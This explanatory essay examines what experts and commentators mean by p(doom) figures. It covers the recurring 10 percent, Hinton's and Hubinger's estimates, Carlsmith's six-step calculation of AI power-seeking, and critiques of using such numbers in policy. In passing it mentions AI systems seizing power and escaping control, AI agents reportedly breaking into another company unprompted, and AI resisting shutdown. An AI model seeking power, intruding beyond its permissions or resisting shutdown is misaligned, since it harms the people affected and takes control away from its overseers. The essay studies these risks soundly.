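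Echoing alone doesn't explain some of Kauk's findings. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0 percent at $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) to 13.2 percent at $16. Longer reasoning hardly changed the main estimate but raised the upper end of the range models gave around it. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for models released before March 2026.

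More capable models might be using better information about what AI can do, or they might only be better at reproducing what experts have said. Kauk does not claim to know which, and his study used one English prompt on one platform. He proposes to test whether the answers persist when developers leave published p(doom) estimates out of the training data. If a model trained without those estimates still gave 10 percent, its answer would be much harder to dismiss as a repetition of them.

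## What public figures do with 1 percent and 10 percent in AI risk talk

The language models probably picked up their 10 percent from people, and the people best known for such figures don't all use them in the same way. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of modern AI, has given one number as his estimate of the risk and a much lower one as a risk he would still find unacceptable. In 2023 he said he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. That page is on the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the smartest humans). *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Bengio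 told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that with some catastrophes, "even if there was only a 1% chance it could happen, it's not acceptable".

In the second remark, Bengio means that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would be serious enough to act on. The words "if there was only" suggest that he thinks the real chance is higher, as does his 2023 estimate. Reporting the 1 percent as his estimate would understate the 2023 figure by a factor of twenty.

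Bengio probably didn't calculate the 1 percent. He applied it both to extinction and to "less radical" catastrophes such as the destruction of democracy, although extinction is worse and should prompt action at a lower probability. Like Cheney's remark about the Pakistani scientists, his sentence leaves open what the response should be. Bengio's own response at the time was fairly modest. He wanted independent experts to examine AI companies' safety methods, and he had started a non-profit, LawZero, with 30 million dollars to build a safer kind of AI. A 1 percent chance of extinction easily justifies both, but we can't tell from "not acceptable" whether it would also justify a ban.

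Bengio does care whether the risk is minute or only small. Some critics compare the fear of AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of infinite reward or punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Bengio replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a 2024 essay, that the median AI researcher had put the risk at 5 percent, which isn't minute. His reply would fail if the 5 percent meant one in a million.

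### Hinton's many answers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, at first refused to give a number. When an interviewer asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*. He would say only that it was "not inconceivable".

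By 2024 he had two numbers. His own estimate of the risk was above 50 percent, but he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he found 10 to 20 percent plausible. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the first number, while most newspapers quote only the second.

Hinton may have been deferring to people he respects, which is a sensible way to form a belief. If he gave a quarter of the weight to his own 50 percent and three quarters to people who say 5 percent, the weighted average would be about 16 percent, which is inside his range. The lower figure would then be a sincere estimate that already includes other people's estimates, and anyone who averaged it with a survey of AI researchers would count some of those opinions twice. Or he may have chosen a figure that he thought the public would accept. Either way, the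 adjustment is hard to reconcile with the idea that he inflates his number to frighten people, since he could have frightened them more by stating his own 50 percent.

Geoffrey Hinton has given the same range for two different events. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. The following April, in an interview that Fortune reported, he gave 10 to 20 percent as the chance that AI systems "will take over", with no time limit, and called it a "wild guess". A takeover needn't kill everyone and could happen after thirty years, so it should be more probable than extinction within thirty. The two answers are consistent only if he thinks nearly every takeover would happen within thirty years and end in extinction, or if his range is wide enough to cover both probabilities.

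In the same interview he said that the probability was very likely above 1 percent and below 99, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. A range that wide means little more than "not inconceivable". Even so, it is open to dispute, because the typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction from AI well below 1 percent.

On 9 September 2026 the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he believed there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. He answered that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate to me", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports that he concluded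 from this that "we should obviously be cautious". Derbyshire had supplied the number, and calling someone else's figure "not unreasonable" commits a speaker to less than volunteering it. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) said he had offered the percentage as a threshold worth considering, not as a prediction. But Hinton used the word "estimate", and if 10 percent only meant "this could happen", he would have had no reason to reject 1 percent.

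Hinton came closest to explaining his figure of 10 to 20 percent at a press meeting in Vienna in October. He said that some deniers say zero and some prophets of doom say 99 percent, while reasonable people like him say there is a significant probability. According to News' *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, the figure shows that the possibility is serious, and it also stands for the hope that "we will probably be fine if we do the right thing". On that account, the figure has to be high enough to worry people and low enough to leave them hope, so 5 or 30 percent would do about as well, but 1 percent would be too low and 90 percent too high.

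### Executives who build it anyway

At a conference in March 2024, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. A year later Hinton said he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk". Each man was citing the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

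But they drew different conclusions from it. Hinton wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as they regulate new drugs. Musk said the likely benefits outweighed the danger, and his company went on building more powerful systems.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on a podcast in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation was 10 to 25 percent. He included misuse and conflict between countries as well as failures of the AI itself. In 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026). That is the top of his earlier range, so his estimate may have risen, but "really, really badly" is too vague to show whether he meant the same event.

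Musk and Amodei may think that a risk of 10 or 25 percent is high enough to justify a lot of safety research but low enough to justify building the technology. If they meant that the risk was high enough that we must stop, they would be condemning their own companies. Competition also matters, because a company that withdraws from the race removes only part of the danger while its rivals carry on. If withdrawing would remove a hundredth of the risk, the risk would have to be a hundred times higher to justify withdrawing than if withdrawing removed all of it. An executive can therefore believe that humanity should stop at 10 percent but that his own company should not, though he also has a financial motive to believe this if he profits from continuing.

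### "Over 10 percent" within a decade

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies on X of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, by Axios's count. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

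Hubinger's first sentence uses "could", which fits any probability above zero. The second is much more definite than most statements of this kind, because it names an event (the death of all humans) and a period. "Personally" also marks it as his own belief. But ">10%" only places his estimate above a familiar round number, and he could have believed 12 percent or 60. Someone might phrase it this way because they see 10 percent as the point where people should start paying attention, or because their belief is vague and they are sure only that it lies above 10 percent.

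Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports a follow-up in which he said that the risk from present models was low. He feared instead that superintelligence would arise from AI systems that improve themselves. His view is therefore consistent with the fact that today's chatbots can't kill everyone.

Some people suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Coxon had already denied this, writing that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. One former employee's testimony can't establish what hundreds of people believe. Still, Coxon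 was attacking the companies that the marketing would help, and "we have no plan" would be a strange marketing message. If he is right, the probabilities people state publicly are more likely to understate their beliefs than to overstate them, which fits what Hinton said about his own figure.

People who repeated the story kept the 10 percent but changed other details. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later writes "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* changes the source, attributing the 10 percent to Coxon. Both articles are about whether anyone should believe such figures, so their writers had more reason than most to be careful with the details. A 10 percent probability over four years is a different claim from the same probability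 over ten, and readers who don't notice the change probably take away only that someone important thinks the danger is serious.

### Looking for the five signs

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Time span | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | About 20 percent | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | Asked others to give him reasons not to worry |
| Bengio, 2025 | 1 percent, as a limit | Extinction or a lesser catastrophe | None | "Not acceptable" |
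| Hinton, December 2024 | 10 to 20 percent | Extinction | 30 years | Governments should regulate |
| Hinton, April 2025 | 10 to 20 percent | AI takes over | None | "You should worry" |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10 percent "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | A decade | Be cautious |
| Musk, 2024 | 10 to 20 percent | AI ends humanity | None | Benefits outweigh the danger |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10 to 25 percent | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None | Probably fine, but work on safety |
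| Amodei, 2025 | 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Build it carefully |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10 percent | AI kills all humans | A decade | There is no plan yet |

The events in the table range from a bad outcome for civilisation to the death of every human being, yet almost all the estimates lie between 10 and 25 percent. Different people gave these estimates, so their disagreements could cancel out. Hinton's estimates are a better test of whether the figure depends on the event, because he gave nearly the same range for three different questions. Most of the others gave no time span, so nobody can check whether their figures would change with the time span.

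Hinton's range also hardly changed as the technology advanced. In Vienna he said that ten years was a good estimate for the arrival of superintelligence, and Infobae reports that he once expected it to take 30 to 50 years. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative in July 2026. If Hinton was at 15 percent and such news was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, he should have moved to 26 percent, which is outside his range. He calls his figure a wild guess, so he should find it easy to change. But reassuring news may have offset the bad, or he may think that an earlier arrival brings the danger sooner without making it larger. Nobody can check whether his private figure, which is above 50 percent, has changed.

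The signs that concern the form of an answer are less informative. All the figures are round, and none of the speakers seems to have answered in odds as well as percentages. The closest case is Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt*, an Austrian report in which Hinton gives humanity an 80 to 90 percent chance of survival, which is consistent with his usual figure of 10 to 20 percent for the opposite outcome.

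It is easier to show that other numbers would have led to the same conclusions. Bengio said so, and Hinton's demand for regulation would hardly change at 3 percent. A comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because in both cases people should try to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book goes furthest, arguing that even 5 percent is far more than anyone needs to justify shutting down the whole field of AI. It also doubts that people's p(doom) figures are anywhere near reality, but tells readers to take them as reports from experts "that we're facing a genuine emergency". This treats everybody else's numbers as claims that the risk is high enough to act on, which is a strange use of figures one doesn't trust. It may be right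 about what worried experts have in common, but it also covers Musk and Amodei, who saw the same emergency and kept building AI.

### People who calculate, revise and defend their numbers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked his figure out step by step. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he published in draft in April 2021, he asked for the probability that AI systems would seek power, escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the question into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

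1. People will be able to build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced capabilities, at a feasible cost (65 percent).
2. They will have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do over 1 trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
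5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. The loss will amount to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to over 10 percent. He clearly meant the number as a degree of belief, since he named the event and the date, showed how he calculated it, and reported when he changed it. Anyone who disagrees can say which step is wrong. A reader who thinks the third step is 80 percent likely rather than 40 would double the result.

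Carlsmith's method makes an estimate easier to inspect but doesn't make the estimate accurate. All six inputs are judgments, and small differences in them compound. Assigning 80 percent to each of six steps gives a total of 26 percent, while assigning 90 percent gives 53 percent. Reviewers who filled in the same kind of steps arrived at totals from far below 1 percent to above 75 percent. Carlsmith's case also weakens one of the five signs, because he presumably thought that 5 percent and 10 percent both called for serious work on the problem, yet both figures were estimates.

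Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method for training language models on human feedback, gave different figures for different definitions of catastrophe. In 2023 he gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future in that period. The second event includes nearly everything in the first, so it should have the higher number, and 46 is an unlikely choice for a slogan. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in the same year that his estimate was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. If he had used 20 percent only to say that the matter was urgent, he would have had no need to change it.

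Other people defend their figures against different ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2023 that doom was 70 percent likely and that people who put it below "say, 20%" were being very unreasonable. His objection shows that he thought the evidence supported a particular range, because if he cared only about whether the risk was high enough to act on, he would have welcomed someone at 15 percent as an ally. Hinton's impatience with 1 percent is a milder example.

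Much lower estimates also support this view, because people who dispute a number treat it as a claim that could be wrong. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause disasters of various sizes. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Hubinger gave a more than 10 percent chance to a much narrower event, the death of all humans within a decade, so he and these forecasters can't both be right. However, the forecasters are language models and may be repeating opinions in their sources.

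Yet low figures can be markers too. Lists of p(doom) estimates often say that Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, put the figure at "less than 0.01 percent" and called AI catastrophe less likely than an asteroid. But 0.01 percent is at least fifty times the chance that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth in a century. If the lists are right, he probably meant "negligible" by both phrases.

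The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he avoided the subject because he feared what he might have to do about it. He wonders whether, if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He evidently thinks he would have to do less if the probability were much lower.

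He also repeats the argument that mathematicians should work on AI safety because reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives on average. This is right if he means a tenth of a percentage point, in which case the original risk doesn't affect the result. Going from 1 percent to 0.9 saves as many lives on average as going from 30 to 29.9. But if he means a tenth of a percent of the existing risk, the result depends on how large that risk is, and for a risk of 10 percent the reduction would save about 800,000 lives on average.

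### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on any of these figures. They made the case in 2024 and republished it in 2026, with a new preface, as Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that a 10 percent risk over a few decades would be high enough to make AI a top priority for society, but they dispute that anyone knows the risk is 10 percent. If "10 percent" is read only as a threshold for action, they have nothing to dispute.

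Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in three ways. The first is to count past cases, which requires a suitable reference class. Some people have tried using animal extinctions or the industrial revolution as that class, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

The second way to arrive at a probability is to deduce it from a reliable theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect, because he knows the man is working through a fixed set of plaster busts in search of a hidden jewel. Astronomers can do something similar with asteroids, which obey known physical laws. Nobody has such a theory of how societies will develop AI. Carlsmith's calculation has the form of a deduction, but he had to rely on judgment for every premise.

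The third way is to trust the forecaster's judgment, but nobody can build a record of judging extinctions correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that "an expert said 10 percent" isn't one. They are especially worried about measures that burden some people more than others, such as limits on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify.

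In the 2026 preface, they say that they support forecasting in general and don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. Narayanan advises a panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also held the 2022 tournament. They object to the effect on people who hear a percentage and assume that a tested method produced it.

Bengio had considered a similar objection shortly before their essay appeared. He agrees that nobody has a quantitative model of how AI and society will develop, and that polls of experts can't determine policy alone. He still gives such polls some weight, about as much as he gives economists' long-range forecasts, because experts know things intuitively that they can't easily write down. But his main argument doesn't use numbers. He argues that machines smarter than people are plausible, that they could acquire dangerous goals in many ways (a person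 could simply give them some), and that nobody knows how to control them. He thinks this is enough to justify research and precautions.

An unreliable estimate is also no reason to assume that the risk is low. If nobody can defend an estimate of 10 percent, the same is true of one in a million, and a government that does nothing is acting as if the smaller number were right. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody can calculate the odds of an alien invasion either, and governments don't prepare for one. That is fair, but treating AI the same way means judging that it is more like an alien invasion than a pandemic, which is itself a rough estimate of probability.

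How much the unreliability of these estimates matters depends on the measure. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.4 percent and Hubinger, who puts it at 10 percent, should both support the 10-billion-dollar safety programme discussed earlier, because both estimates are far above its threshold. But suppose that restricting downloadable models would cost 1 trillion dollars and remove a hundredth of the risk. With extinction valued as before, the threshold would be 1.25 percent, which lies between the two estimates, so a government would have to decide whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against the expensive and unequal measures they chose as their example, and has little force against cheap ones.

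Newer forecasting projects address part of the problem. AIRO asks about losses as small as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and people will be able to see whether those happen. Harford suggests that we could learn something about larger disasters from the answers. They could expose forecasters who have no idea what AI will do next year. But forecasters who predict smaller losses well may not predict extinction well, particularly if it would come from a kind of AI that didn't exist when they were tested.

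### The plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked *New York Times* readers to imagine boarding a plane that half the engineers who built it said had a 10 percent chance of crashing. They were adapting a survey in which about half the AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In September 2026 Axios used a version in which Boeing's head of safety warns that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe.

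The airplane comparison shows well how large 10 percent is. Fewer than one commercial flight in a million ends in a fatal crash. Suppose a passenger values a trip at 1,000 dollars and her own life at 10 million. She would then stay home if her chance of dying were above 0.01 percent, and 10 percent is a thousand times higher. Most people would also refuse to fly at 1 percent or half a percent. Harari and his co-authors could have used any of those figures, so they are using 10 percent to mean that the risk is high enough to act on, whatever the surveyed researchers meant by it.

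The comparison with aircraft is also fair in that the warning comes from the builders. Aircraft makers must show that a new plane is safe before anyone can sell tickets, and people alarmed by 10 percent are often asking why AI companies don't have to do the same.

Engineers can test wings and count failures, so a passenger who hears "10 percent" from them should take it as a measurement. Hubinger has no comparable tests or failure counts to support his number. The passenger can also refuse to board and lose only a trip, while nobody can leave the planet, and a country that stops building AI gives up possible cures and wealth without stopping its rivals. Patients accept operations with a 10 percent risk of death when the disease is more likely to kill them. Anyone who thinks AI would save a vast number of lives will find the operation a closer comparison than the flight, although the patient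 has agreed to the surgery and most of humanity has not agreed to AI.

Passengers also can't change the risk of a crash once the doors close. The risk from AI still depends on what people do, which is what Hinton meant by doing the right thing. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related objection to p(doom) itself on their website. A person might give a high figure because she thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe, or because she thinks people could but won't bother. Yudkowsky and Soares want a separate probability for each thing society might do, and they fear that a single high number will make people give up. Axios's version of the plane comparison partly avoids these problems because it describes planes that Boeing hasn't finished designing, which passengers could still insist on grounding.

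In one respect the comparison understates the danger. A plane crash leaves other people alive to investigate it and fix the next plane.

### Ten percent inside the lab and outside it

*Axios* attributes the September uproar to AI researchers and the public interpreting the same figure differently. It says researchers "speak a probabilistic dialect", in which a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public takes it as a safety warning. *Axios* doesn't name any researcher who uses the figure this way, and Hubinger's "earnestly" suggests that he, at least, wasn't speaking in shorthand.

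Many people on the forum LessWrong discuss AI risk in percentages. Valentine (2026), who is familiar with this usage, wrote *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* for the forum. He says that to its members, "a 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone" means something close to "it seems unlikely but far from impossible". Read that way, the percentage conveys little more than that the catastrophe is possible, although "unlikely" still rules out 80 percent and "far from impossible" rules out one in a million.

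He thinks outsiders make a different mistake from the one *Axios* describes. Most of the probabilities they meet come from weather forecasts, polls and surgeons, so they assume that an expert's percentage comes from a well-understood procedure. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) makes the same complaint about Hubinger's post. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05 percent chance of going bust and later admits to guessing. The client would be angry even if the guess had been sincere.

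So the public may take the number more literally than the people who state it. A listener who believes Anthropic calculated the 10 percent will find it more frightening than one who knows it is a guess, and will feel more cheated on learning that it is one. Some of the anger in September looks like this. Harford doubts that exchanging such figures is a good way to begin a conversation about AI. He points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation. Even an accurate number may not help much. He describes a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but failed to ask whether customers would want mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the risk was 10 percent still wouldn't know whether to prepare for engineered viruses or for AI systems that resist being switched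 off.

Valentine suggests several ways for a researcher to speak more clearly, but each has a drawback. She could explain that no good model exists, that experts disagree and that she would say 20 percent if forced to choose, but journalists will quote only the 20 percent. She could say there is "a small but serious chance", which omits her estimate. She could cite a survey, which omits her own view. Or she could decline to give a number and say only that the risk is far too high, enough to make it the most important policy priority.

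The last of these states a threshold judgment openly, without a percentage that someone might mistake for a measurement. An official who trusted the speaker would learn from it that AI belongs at the top of the agenda, so Valentine is too harsh when he complains that it conveys hardly anything. But she couldn't tell from it whether to pay for more research or to ban superintelligence, and she might well ask the speaker for a number.
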